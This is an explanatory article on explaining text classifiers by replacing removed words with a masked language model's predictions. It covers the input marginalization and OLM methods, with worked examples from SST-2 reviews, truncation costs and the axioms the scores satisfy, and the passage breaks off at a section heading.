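# Replacing removed words with a masked language model's predictions when explaining text classifiers

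## Removing a word from a text classifier's input

Input marginalization and OLM (short for "occlusion and language modeling"), both from 2020, are closely related methods for explaining the output of text classifiers, programs that sort texts under labels such as "positive" and "negative". Each method removes a word from a text, uses a language model to propose words for the gap, and measures how much the classifier's output changes on average with those words in its place. They extend an older, simpler family of methods, called occlusion or erasure, that removes a word, runs the classifier again, and takes the change in output as the word's importance. The older methods leave open what to put in place of the removed word, which has to be decided because a classifier can process only a complete text.

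A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for each label; these probabilities add up to 1. Many of the classifiers in this literature build on BERT, a neural network introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position, and passes these vectors through 12 layers (24 in the larger version) in which every token's vector can use information from all the others. Every text begins with a special token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the text. To make a classifier, one adds a single layer that converts this summary into a probability for each label, then trains the entire network on labelled examples. This second round of training is called fine-tuning.

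*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the first of the two methods, uses the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." as its example. The paper's sentiment classifier gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.979 and "negative" the remaining 0.021.

Film reviews are one of several kinds of text on which researchers have tried these methods. The datasets that recur are:

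- SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral").
- e-SNLI: the SNLI pairs together with explanations from human annotators, who also highlighted the words that justify each label.
- MNLI: about 400,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, from many genres of writing.
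- CoLA: single sentences, acceptable or unacceptable as English. "They can sing" is acceptable and "many evidence was provided" is not.
- MultiRC: passages of several sentences, each with a question and a candidate answer that the classifier must judge right or wrong.

### Leave-one-out

The figure of 0.979 doesn't show which words produced it, so an attribution assigns each token a number, which is positive if the token raised the probability of the label in question and negative if it lowered it. The numbers apply to only one text and one label. "Great" may be the main reason a review of a comedy gets its label, but have no effect in "a great many extras".

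Leave-one-out is the most direct way to get such numbers. If f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives the label for the text x, then

attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i).

For a text of n words, this takes n + 1 runs of the classifier and needs no access to its inner workings. Harbecke and Alt (2020), who proposed OLM in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, start from the same formula and point out that its second term is "not accurately defined". The function f accepts sequences of tokens, and "x without word i" does not specify a sequence until we define what happens at position i. Existing methods define this in several ways.

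Deletion removes the word and closes the gap, so without "great" the classifier receives "It's also, clearly, fun." The text is one token shorter, and every later token moves one position earlier, which in BERT changes its vector slightly. Here the result is still a sentence a critic could have written, but deletion often leaves unnatural text. In an example from Harbecke and Alt, deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a."

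Replacing a removed word with a fixed placeholder token keeps the text the same length. The most common placeholder is [PAD], which is normally added to the end of a short text to make it as long as the others in a batch. In an erasure experiment, it appears in the middle of a sentence, as in "It's also, clearly, [PAD] fun." Kim and colleagues call this zero erasure because [PAD] is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary. A similar method, easily confused with this one, replaces the word's vector with a vector of zeros. [PAD] is an ordinary vocabulary entry, so its vector need not consist of zeros.

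Replacing the removed word with [UNK] makes the classifier process the sentence as if that word were outside its vocabulary. BERT splits most rare words into parts that are in its vocabulary, so [UNK] seldom appears in the training data of a classifier that uses that vocabulary.

A removed word could be replaced with [MASK], the token that marks hidden words while BERT learns from raw text. However, Devlin and colleagues note that [MASK] never appears during fine-tuning, so a classifier made from BERT was trained to predict the words hidden by [MASK], but not on labelled examples containing it. If the classifier was trained from scratch, its training didn't include [MASK] at all. Kim and colleagues left [MASK] out of their comparison for this reason and used [PAD] and [UNK] as baselines.

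In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) add an option that leaves the text unchanged. They edit the network's attention mask, which controls which positions the layers can use, so that the layers skip the word.

The choice among these fillers can change an attribution a great deal. For the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly labelled negative, Harbecke and Alt report that the largest score of any token was 1 with deletion and 0.35 with [UNK]. Harbecke's master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), extends the paper and compares the two fillers over whole datasets, using versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the classifiers. For each text, he computed the correlation between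 the deletion scores and the [UNK] scores, where 1 would mean the same pattern of scores, and then averaged over the texts. The average was 0.73 on MNLI, 0.64 on SST-2 and only 0.35 on CoLA. The classifier and the texts were the same for both fillers, so the filler alone accounts for the disagreement, though these correlations do not show which filler is better.

Much of the argument over fillers concerns out-of-distribution inputs. Hase and colleagues define these as inputs that do not come from the distribution of the model's training data, or of its fine-tuning data if it was fine-tuned. An SST-2 classifier is trained on sentences from film reviews, so a review with [MASK] in the middle is out-of-distribution. So is a sentence from a rental contract, even if its grammar is perfect. Ungrammatical inputs can also be less out-of-distribution for some classifiers than for others. A CoLA classifier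 is trained on thousands of faulty sentences, so the fragments left by deleting words may be closer to its training data than to an SST-2 classifier's.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma in the film review with [PAD], the probability of "positive" fell from 0.979 to 0.890, so leave-one-out gives that comma an importance score of 0.089. They attribute the drop to the unusual input, but later work has disputed this explanation.

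### What a masked language model returns for a gap

A masked language model can also fill the gap with words that could plausibly have stood there. BERT is such a model before it is fine-tuned into a classifier. It is trained mainly to guess hidden tokens in unlabeled text, which consists of 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this training with the sentence "this movie is great". The training program hides "great", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model so that "great" would get a higher probability next time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so a confident wrong guess receives a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

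The program picks 15% of the tokens in each text at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues illustrate the three cases with "my dog is hairy", which becomes "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or stays the same. They used this mixture because [MASK] does not appear in fine-tuning, and a model that had learned to predict only at [MASK] would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap. In the film review, it can use both "It's also, clearly" and "great fun", while a language model that works from left to right could use only "It's also, clearly".

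Once trained, the model returns the whole list of 30,000 probabilities for a gap, rather than a single word. For the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", the list gives the word "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" 0.002.

The probability is spread more widely at some positions than at others. Harbecke drew 100 replacements for each token of another review, "good film, but very glum", from the smaller version of BERT. The model predicted the original comma 84 times and the original "but" 87 times. The replacements for "good" varied more, and included "good" 34 times, "nice" 10 times, "great" 3 times and "bad" twice. For "glum", the most frequent replacement was "bad", with 26 draws, followed by "short" with 11. The original word can therefore be among the replacements even though it is hidden from the model. The replacements also reflect general English more than the language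 of film reviews. The most frequent replacement for "film" was "looking", and the resulting phrase, "good looking, but very glum", is fluent but no longer describes a film.

### Differences in probability and in log-odds

The two methods from 2020 compare the classifier's two outputs on different scales. Harbecke and Alt subtract one probability from the other, so their scores lie between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds. The odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Base-2 log-odds are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0 bits, and a probability of 0.8, or odds of four to one, corresponds to 2 bits.

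Probability and log-odds differ most when the classifier is nearly certain. In the film review, the fall in probability from 0.979 to 0.890 is a fall in log-odds from 5.54 to 3.02 bits, or about 2.5 bits. An equal fall in probability from 0.589 to 0.500 is only about 0.5 bits. Log-odds therefore give much more weight to changes near 0 and 1, which a confident classifier often produces. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so a practical implementation has to move those probabilities slightly inward.

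### Origins before 2020

Both scales, and the idea of averaging over replacements, go back to *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008). The paper deals with classifiers in general, whose inputs are features such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and scores a feature by how much the prediction changes when its value is unknown. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reviews the 2008 paper's three ways to make a value unknown. The first is to mark it as missing, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, which is infeasible for a large neural network with thousands of features. The third is to try each of the feature's possible values and average the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to the more probable values.

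Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko averaged the classifier's output over the possible values of the removed feature, weighting each value by its overall frequency and ignoring the other features of the input. In a text, this would give the most common words the most weight in every gap, so "the" would be a leading candidate even between "clearly," and "fun".

Work on language models adopted erasure without the averaging. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They compared three networks that process a sentence word by word, a type older than BERT. Erasing "greatest" gave an average score of 9.5 in a network that reads in both directions, 5.6 in its one-directional counterpart and 0.7 in the simplest of the three. The networks ranked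 in the same order by accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that the better networks focus more sharply on sentiment words, though this score cannot separate sensitivity to the word from sensitivity to the gap left by erasing it. Some words had negative scores. For example, the two-directional network predicted the correct label better when "enjoying" was erased from the complaint "i should be enjoying this".

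When Li and colleagues erase a single dimension of a word's vector, they set it to 0. For whole words, they write only of erasing or removing them, so it is unclear what, if anything, took the word's place. Kim and colleagues interpret this as replacing the word with zero, while Harbecke interprets it as deleting the word, so they attribute different baselines to the same paper.

The remaining step came from computer vision, where Zintgraf and colleagues objected to the 2008 shortcut because a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it. They removed square patches, typically 10 pixels wide, from photographs and drew replacements from a statistical model of such patches given a narrow border of surrounding pixels. With ten draws per patch, one photograph took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. The resulting maps, judged by eye on a small selection of images, concentrated more closely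 on the object than maps made with the shortcut, which also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues also noted that a pixel scores highly under their scheme only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

A masked language model directly gives the probability distribution of a word given the words around it, and both 2020 papers use BERT for this.

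## How averaging over a masked language model's predictions works

Input marginalization (IM) and OLM both define a classifier's output for a text with a gap as a weighted average. Each token in the masked model's vocabulary takes a turn in the gap, the classifier processes the resulting text, and its output counts in proportion to the probability that the masked model gives that token. If x₋ᵢ is the text x with a gap at position i, then

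f(x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, p(w | x₋ᵢ) is the masked model's probability for w, and f(x₋ᵢ, w) is the classifier's probability for the label when w fills the gap.

The two 2020 papers derive this formula differently. Kim and colleagues use the standard rule for an unknown quantity, which says that the probability of the label given an incomplete text is the sum, over all possible completions, of each completion's probability times the probability of the label given that completion. Statisticians call this marginalizing out the unknown, which gives the method its name. Harbecke and Alt start from the classifier's average output over real texts that match x everywhere except at position i. The true distribution of such texts is unknown, so they approximate it with a language model's distribution. In both derivations, the sum combines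 two separately trained models. The result is the average output of this classifier when BERT fills the gap, and any error in BERT's probabilities carries over into the attribution.

A fixed filler is a special case of the same formula. Leave-one-out with [PAD] gives [PAD] a probability of 1 and every other token 0. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024), which uses IM scores in training new models, includes a variant that puts all the probability on [MASK].

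### The algorithm

Kim and colleagues' procedure needs a classifier, a text, a label, the masked model's vocabulary and a small threshold, which they set at 0.00001 (10⁻⁵). It has the following steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original text and record the label's probability.
2. Replace the token at position i with [MASK] and run BERT once, which gives a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary.
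3. Discard all candidates whose probability does not exceed the threshold.
4. Put each remaining candidate in the gap, run the classifier, and multiply its output by the candidate's probability.
5. Add up these products and divide by the total probability of the remaining candidates. This is the estimate of f(x₋ᵢ).
6. Convert the original probability and the estimate to log-odds. The attribution is the first minus the second.
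7. Restore the original token and repeat steps 2 to 6 for the next position.

Only BERT receives text containing [MASK], and it was trained on such text. The classifier receives complete texts, each with an ordinary token from BERT's vocabulary in place of [MASK]. The classifier must accept BERT's tokens, so Kim and colleagues used BERT's tokenizer for all their classifiers, including those built on two older types of network.

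The pseudocode in their paper leaves out the division in step 5, although the accompanying equation includes it. This matters on a log-odds scale. Suppose the remaining candidates hold 99% of the probability and none of them changes the classifier's output from 0.979. With the division, the average is 0.979 and the token scores 0, but omitting it lowers the average to 0.969 and raises the score to 0.57 bits, even though the token makes no difference to the classifier.

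### The film review in numbers

For the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun.", Kim and colleagues show the following values:

| Filler | Masked model's probability | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| , (the original) | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| a | 0.009 | 0.977 |
| not | 0.002 | 0.457 |
| [PAD] | (fixed filler) | 0.890 |

The comma, "a" and "not" together have a probability of 0.989. The other 30,519 candidates share the remaining 0.011. If we use only the three candidates shown, step 5 gives

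0.978 × 0.979 + 0.009 × 0.977 + 0.002 × 0.457 = 0.96717

0.96717 / 0.989 = 0.97793.

The comma's score is 0.979 − 0.97793, or about 0.001, as a difference in probability, and 5.54 − 5.47, or about 0.07 bits, as a difference in log-odds. With [PAD], the scores were 0.089 and 2.5 bits. Averaging makes the comma's score about 80 times smaller in probability and about 35 times smaller in bits.

The candidates missing from the table can't reverse this result. If the classifier's output were 0 for all of them, the average would be 0.967 and the comma would score 0.66 bits. If the output were 1, the comma would score 0.06 bits. Both scores are far below the 2.5 bits from [PAD].

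Almost all of the comma's small score comes from one unlikely candidate, "not", which accounts for about 98% of the difference between the original output and the average. "Not" has a probability of only 0.2%, but it changes "clearly, great fun" into "clearly not great fun" and cuts the classifier's output by more than half. "A" is more than four times as probable as "not" but barely changes the output, and the original comma doesn't change it at all.

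In step 6, IM averages the probabilities before taking the log-odds, and this order also affects the result. Taking the log-odds for each candidate and then averaging them would give the comma a score of about 0.013 bits, less than a fifth of its IM score. Because log-odds magnify changes near a probability of 1, a rare candidate that changes the label has more influence when the averaging comes first.

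### How OLM differs from IM

OLM uses the same average but makes different choices around it:

| | IM | OLM |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Difference in log-odds, in bits | Difference in probability |
| Range | No fixed limits | −1 to 1 |
| Candidates | Every token above a probability of 10⁻⁵ | 100 random draws |
| Unit removed | One token | One word or punctuation mark |
| Classifiers in the 2020 paper | BERT and two older types of network | RoBERTa |

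OLM's attribution is

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x₋ᵢ, w).

Harbecke interprets a word's OLM score as the information that the word adds for the classifier beyond what the rest of the text provides. If the classifier gives a label a probability of p for a particular text, every OLM score for that label lies between p − 1 and p, a narrower range than −1 to 1. In the film review, where p is 0.979, no word can score below −0.021, however strongly it counts against "positive". IM uses log-odds, which have no lower limit, so it can give a large negative score to a word that makes a confident prediction less confident.

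OLM estimates the sum by drawing 100 replacements from the masked model's distribution and averaging the classifier's outputs. A word drawn 20 times has a weight of 20%. Likely candidates get approximately the right weight, but OLM often misses unlikely ones. The word "not" has a probability of 0.002 in the comma's gap, so the chance that it never appears in 100 draws is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. In that case the comma scores almost exactly 0. If "not" is drawn once, its weight is 1% rather than 0.2%, and the comma's score rises to about 0.005, five times the value from the sum. Both errors are tiny on OLM's scale but would be more noticeable on a log-odds scale, so the threshold suits IM better than random draws would.

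The sampling error is larger when the classifier's output varies more from one replacement to another. The standard error of an average over 100 draws is one tenth of the standard deviation of the outputs. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the standard error of an OLM score is at most about 0.05. Repeating the sampling may therefore reverse the ranking of two words whose scores differ by only a few hundredths.

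Using whole words as the unit also makes it easier to combine BERT with other classifiers. RoBERTa splits text into tokens differently from BERT, so a BERT token may have no direct counterpart in RoBERTa's vocabulary. A whole word can go into the text as ordinary characters, which RoBERTa's tokenizer then splits.

Scores from IM and OLM differ considerably from those of the older methods. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between IM and zero erasure. Harbecke and Alt report average correlations between OLM and deletion of 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA. The averages between OLM and [UNK] replacement were 0.58, 0.47 and 0.21. On all three datasets, deletion and [UNK] replacement correlated more strongly with each other than either did with OLM. Sampling error, which affects only OLM, may explain part of the gap.

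### OLM-S

Two gaps can have the same average output for different reasons. In one, every replacement may leave the classifier undecided. In the other, half of the replacements may make it certain of "positive" and the other half certain of "negative". Harbecke and Alt therefore add a measure called OLM-S, where the S stands for sensitivity. It is the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the replacements:

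s(i) = √( Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · (f(x₋ᵢ, w) − μ)² ),

where μ is the average output for the gap.

Harbecke and Alt's example is the word "forced" in the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." In 100 draws from BERT, the most frequent replacement was "familiar", which came up nine times. With "familiar", "cold", "old" or "quiet", the classifier's probability for "negative" was about 1. With "warm", "beautiful", "sweet" or "wonderful", it fell below 0.001. They list the 16 replacements that came up at least twice, which make up 43 of the draws. Over those 43, the average probability of "negative" is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for values between 0 and 1. The classifier's prediction for this review thus depends heavily on the first word, even though the review ends in "thoroughly condescending".

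OLM-S does not depend on the original word, because the masked model never receives it. If the critic had written "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the first position would have the same OLM-S. Harbecke therefore does not recommend OLM-S as a measure of a word's importance. He suggests using it alongside OLM, for example to check whether a word with an OLM score near 0 is in a position where other words would have changed the label. In his thesis, the average correlation between OLM and OLM-S was 0.78 on SST-2, 0.61 on MNLI and 0.56 on CoLA.

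### Cost and truncation

The masked model adds little computation, because one run per position gives the probabilities of all candidates. But the classifier has to run once for each candidate at each position. An SST-2 text has about 20 tokens on average, so the full sum takes about 610,000 classifier runs per text, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

The threshold in step 3 removes most of this work. Kim and colleagues call the procedure adaptively truncated marginalization, because the number of candidates above the threshold varies with the position. At the comma in the film review, a handful of tokens hold almost all of the probability, while a gap for an adjective may have thousands of plausible candidates. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the procedure discards about 29,700 candidates per position on average. Each one is negligible, but together they could hold as much as 0.3 of the probability,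 so it isn't obvious in advance that they can be ignored. Kim and colleagues tested this by correlating the truncated scores with those from the full sum:

| Candidates kept | Average number per position | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |
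| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 0.9823 |

They chose a threshold of 10⁻⁵, which reduces the number of runs for a 20-token text to about 16,000. Thresholds also do better than fixed numbers of candidates, with fewer runs. A threshold of 10⁻³ keeps 33 candidates on average and gives a higher correlation than the top 100. A fixed number wastes runs on unlikely words when the gap is predictable and leaves out plausible words when many would fit.

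OLM runs the classifier at most 100 times per position, or 2,000 times for a text of 20 tokens. It usually needs fewer runs, because repeated draws of the same word need only one. For the full stop at the end of "good film, but very glum.", all 100 draws returned the full stop, so that position needed one run. Harbecke estimates the savings from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to a power α. If α is greater than 1, the number of different words among k draws grows in proportion to k^(1/α), so doubling the number of draws less than doubles the number of runs.

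In *Double Trouble*, a re-examination of IM, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) truncated the sum much further, keeping only BERT's top 10 candidates. A 20-token text then needs about 200 runs. On average, the top 10 held 81% of the probability on SST-2, 90% on e-SNLI and 92% on MultiRC. However, the results had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those from their own reproduction of the original IM on 8,720 SST-2 texts.

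The five texts printed side by side have correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, all higher than the average text's. Even in these texts, a word's score can change a great deal. In "unfortunately, it's not silly fun unless you enjoy really bad movies", which the classifier labelled negative, "fun" scores 0.76 bits with the original threshold and almost exactly 0 with the top 10. The score of "bad" rises from 1.36 to 2.42 bits.

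The log-odds scale probably explains part of this. Suppose a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.9996, as Pham and colleagues' classifier did for one of the five texts. A single candidate with a probability of 0.001 that completely reverses the prediction then adds about 1.8 bits to the word's score, but would add only 0.001 on the probability scale. In many gaps, such a candidate would not be in the top 10. Text length may matter too, because Pham and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each text, and one changed score can sharply lower the correlation for a phrase of four or five tokens.

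Pham and colleagues nevertheless found that the two versions led to the same conclusions about IM as a whole. On a test that deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the classifier's output falls, the original version scored 0.478 and the top-10 version 0.473. They used the top-10 version in all their experiments. It is a reasonable substitute for the original when scores are averaged over a dataset, but the two can give quite different explanations of a single text.

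### Two tokens at once

When only one word is replaced, the rest of the text can still convey most of its meaning. Harbecke gives the example "good film, but very glum", where any two of the words "good", "but" and "glum" arguably determine the sentiment of the third. Measuring the joint contribution of two words requires removing both and averaging over pairs of replacements.

Kim and colleagues extend the formula to two positions i and j. If v is the candidate for position i and w the candidate for position j,

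f(x₋ᵢⱼ) = Σ Σ p(v, w | x₋ᵢⱼ) · f(x₋ᵢⱼ, v, w).

BERT does not directly give the joint probability p(v, w | x₋ᵢⱼ), since it returns a separate list for each gap. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability into two factors that BERT can supply:

p(v, w | x₋ᵢⱼ) = p(w | x₋ᵢⱼ) · p(v | x₋ᵢⱼ, w).

To compute the probability of each pair of replacement words v and w at positions i and j, we mask both positions and run BERT once, which gives p(w | x₋ᵢⱼ) for every w. Then we insert one candidate w at position j, leave position i masked, and run BERT again, which gives the probability of every candidate v given that w. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of the pair, and we repeat this for each w. As before, we weight the classifier's outputs by these probabilities, add them up, and subtract the log-odds of the result from the original log-odds. The same procedure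 works for words that are far apart.

The second run of BERT is necessary because the two words depend on each other. Suppose we mask "great fun" in the film review, and BERT predicts "great" or "a" for the first gap and "fun" or "mess" for the second. If we multiplied the probabilities from the two lists, "a fun" could get as much weight as "a mess". When BERT runs again with "a" filled in, it can give "fun" a lower probability and "mess" a higher one.

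For a pair of positions, the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of candidates per position. The full sum has about 932 million terms. With 791 candidates per position, it still takes about 626,000 runs of the classifier and 792 runs of BERT. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* also replaces groups of words together and computes one score for each group, because scoring every token separately becomes impractical in long texts.

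The chain rule also works in the opposite order, starting with position i. For a true joint distribution, both orders give the same probability. BERT's training does not guarantee this, because the model learns to predict each hidden token separately, not to assign a probability to a pair. The joint score can therefore depend slightly on which gap we fill first.

A left-to-right language model doesn't have this inconsistency, since it assigns a probability to the entire text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) use such a model to compute the one-token average. They put each vocabulary token in the gap and use Bayes' rule to calculate its probability, dividing the probability of the text containing it by the sum of the probabilities of the texts for all candidates. Their method explains a model's response to a prompt, and that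 same model supplies both factors in each term of the average, so the method doesn't use a separate BERT.

### One token per gap

In practice, the formula covers only a small part of what could fill a gap, because each replacement is exactly one token. In "It's a masterpiece.", BERT can replace "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure", but not with "waste of time". Harbecke calls this one of the main practical weaknesses of OLM and notes that a natural replacement may need more or fewer tokens than the original. IM has the same limit.

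OLM masks a whole word, even if it consists of several tokens, and replaces it with a single token. If the masked model predicts only part of a word, the classifier receives a fragment. Harbecke chose BERT partly because it mostly predicts whole words, which many other masked models do less reliably. IM removes one token at a time, which causes a different problem with rare words. If BERT's tokenizer splits the name "Soderbergh" into several tokens, IM hides only one of them, and the masked model can predict it from the others. Each token may then get a low score even if the whole name matters to the classifier.

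The words around the gap also restrict the replacements. Some verbs require a particular preposition, as in "depends on". If we remove "depends" but leave "on", the masked model gives more weight to verbs that go with "on", such as "relies". A verb such as "consists" needs "of", so it gets little weight even if it suits the rest of the sentence. Harbecke observes that some of the verb's information therefore stays in the text.

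He suggests a remedy for each of these problems but did not test any of them. Beam search, which builds a word part by part while keeping several of the most promising partial results, would let the masked model produce words made of more than one token. A more ambitious option is a model that encodes the meaning of the sentence without the removed word and writes a new sentence of any length and structure from that encoding. This would free the replacement from the original wording, but the model would need some indication of what kind of information is missing. If the removed word is the strong adjective that gave a review its sentiment, the new sentence could easily express no sentiment at all, and the classifier would have to label a text unlike those in its training data.

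## What the formula implies about a word's score

Some properties of an OLM or IM score follow from the formula alone, whatever the text or the classifier. Harbecke and Alt base much of their case for OLM on such properties. They argue that an explanation method should come from theory rather than experiments, because the aim is to analyze the classifier and not people's understanding of it. They list four properties, which they call axioms, and prove that OLM has all of them:

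- Class zero-sum: a word's scores for all the labels add up to zero.
- Implementation invariance: two classifiers that give the same output for every possible text receive the same scores, however they work inside.
- Linearity: if a classifier's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of other classifiers, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Sensitivity-1: a word's score is the change in output when the word is occluded.

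Harbecke and Alt introduced class zero-sum, the property that a word's scores for all the labels add up to 0. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for the original text and for every text with a replacement, so the averages over the replacements also add up to 1. Subtracting these averages from the original probabilities therefore gives scores that add up to 0. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", a word that scores 0.3 for "positive" scores −0.3 for "negative". Harbecke and Alt wanted to rule out methods that can give a word a positive score for every label, since such scores do not show which label the word supports.

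OLM satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Some methods that pass scores backwards through a network's layers do not. The guarantee covers only the classifier, so the same classifier can receive different scores if a different masked language model is used. Linearity is useful for a classifier that averages the outputs of several networks. Sensitivity-1 adds little because it restates the formula on which OLM is based, and Harbecke notes that it "could also be named the occlusion axiom".

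Deletion also satisfies all four axioms if we score it as a difference in probability, so they give no reason to prefer OLM to deletion. IM satisfies fewer of them, because of its log-odds:

| Property | OLM | IM | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class zero-sum | Yes | Only with two labels | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity-1 | Yes | Only in log-odds | Yes |
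| A word that the classifier ignores scores 0 | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Suppose hiding a word changes the probabilities of three labels from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The OLM scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The IM scores are 2, −2.58 and 0 bits, which add up to −0.58.

### Why the scores do not add up to the prediction

No method can satisfy both class zero-sum and completeness, an older axiom under which the scores of all the words in a text add up to the classifier's output for the label. Because the outputs for all the labels add up to 1, completeness requires the scores for every word and every label to add up to 1 as well, whereas class zero-sum requires them to add up to 0.

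Harbecke defends the choice of class zero-sum by pointing to texts that contain no evidence for any label. The classifier's probabilities for such a text still add up to 1, and completeness would require a method to distribute them over words that contributed nothing. The two properties no longer conflict if the scores only have to add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for a reference text, because those differences add up to 0 over the labels. OLM does not generally satisfy this weaker version of completeness either.

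OLM scores therefore need not add up to the classifier's output, so they are not shares of a prediction. Harbecke selected CoLA sentences that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, so completeness would require a sum between 0.9 and 1. The average sum was 1.89 for unacceptable sentences and 0.30 for acceptable ones. In the unacceptable sentence "John paid me against the book", replacing "paid" with "pushed", "me" with "damages" or "against" with "for" lowered the probability of "unacceptable" to less than 0.001. Several words can thus each have a score close to the full predicted probability, which makes the sum greater than 1.

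### Words that the classifier ignores

Suppose a classifier gives the same output for a text whichever token stands at position i. Every term f(x₋ᵢ, w) in the average then equals f(x), and the score is

f(x) − Σ p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x) = f(x) − f(x) = 0.

If a classifier gives the same output whichever ordinary word fills a position, the word's score is exactly zero, even if the masked model's predictions are poor, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1. The same is true of IM, provided that it divides by the total probability of the remaining candidates. Deleting the word or replacing it with a placeholder may still produce a nonzero score, because the classifier may respond to [PAD] or to a text that is one token shorter.

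This guarantee requires that we replace only the ignored word. For example, a classifier might use only the word "balloons" in the phrase "hot air balloons". When we hide "balloons", BERT can use "hot" to predict it, but if we hide "hot" as well, BERT's prediction for "balloons" becomes less certain and the classifier's average output changes. Comparing the two averages would make "hot" seem to matter, even though the classifier ignores it.

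Harbecke also describes a stricter axiom, sensitivity, which requires a word's score to be non-zero if and only if the prediction depends on that word. He does not claim that OLM satisfies it. OLM gives a score of zero to any word the classifier ignores, as the axiom requires, but it can also give zero to a word on which the prediction depends.

### The original word among its own replacements

Let p be the probability that the masked model gives to the original word, and let m be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities and divided by their total, 1 − p. We can then split the average for the gap into two parts:

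f(x₋ᵢ) = p · f(x) + (1 − p) · m.

Subtracting this from f(x) gives the score on the probability scale:

score = f(x) − p · f(x) − (1 − p) · m = (1 − p) · (f(x) − m).

The first factor, 1 − p, depends only on the masked language model. The second is the average difference made by replacing the word with another. Since f(x) and m both lie between 0 and 1, their difference is at most 1 in absolute value, so the score is at most 1 − p in absolute value for any classifier. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.95, the word cannot score more than 0.05, even if replacing it with any other word would reverse the prediction.

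Pham and colleagues describe IM in causal terms, with keeping the word as the treatment and "realistically" removing it as the alternative. But in a fraction p of the cases, the language model puts the removed word back. This shrinks the measured effect, as a contaminated control group does in a clinical trial. If 80% of the patients who should receive a placebo receive the drug by mistake, the measured effect is only a fifth of the true effect.

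Harbecke's draws for the review "good film, but very glum" show both factors at work. The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.98. He lists the replacements for "good" that came up at least twice, which account for 75 of the 100 draws. Of these, 34 were "good" itself, so p is 0.45. Over the other 41, which included "nice", "great" and "bad", the average output was 0.54. The score based on these 75 draws is

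(1 − 0.45) × (0.98 − 0.54) = 0.24.

Deletion gave a word in this review a score of 0.98, and Harbecke reports that nearly all of the credit went to "good". Replacing the word with BERT's predictions gave a lower score for two reasons. BERT often returned the original word, which cut the score almost in half, and many of the other replacements were also words of praise. Those other replacements lower the score even though they differ from the original, so a word can have a low score even if it isn't easy to predict exactly.

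The first factor also varies a lot within the sentence. In the same draws, the score could not exceed 0.90 for "very", 0.16 for the comma, 0.13 for "but" and 0 for the full stop. Low limits for punctuation do little harm and help keep the explanation readable. The limit for "but" is more questionable, because the word marks the contrast between the two halves of the review.

### How often BERT predicts the original word

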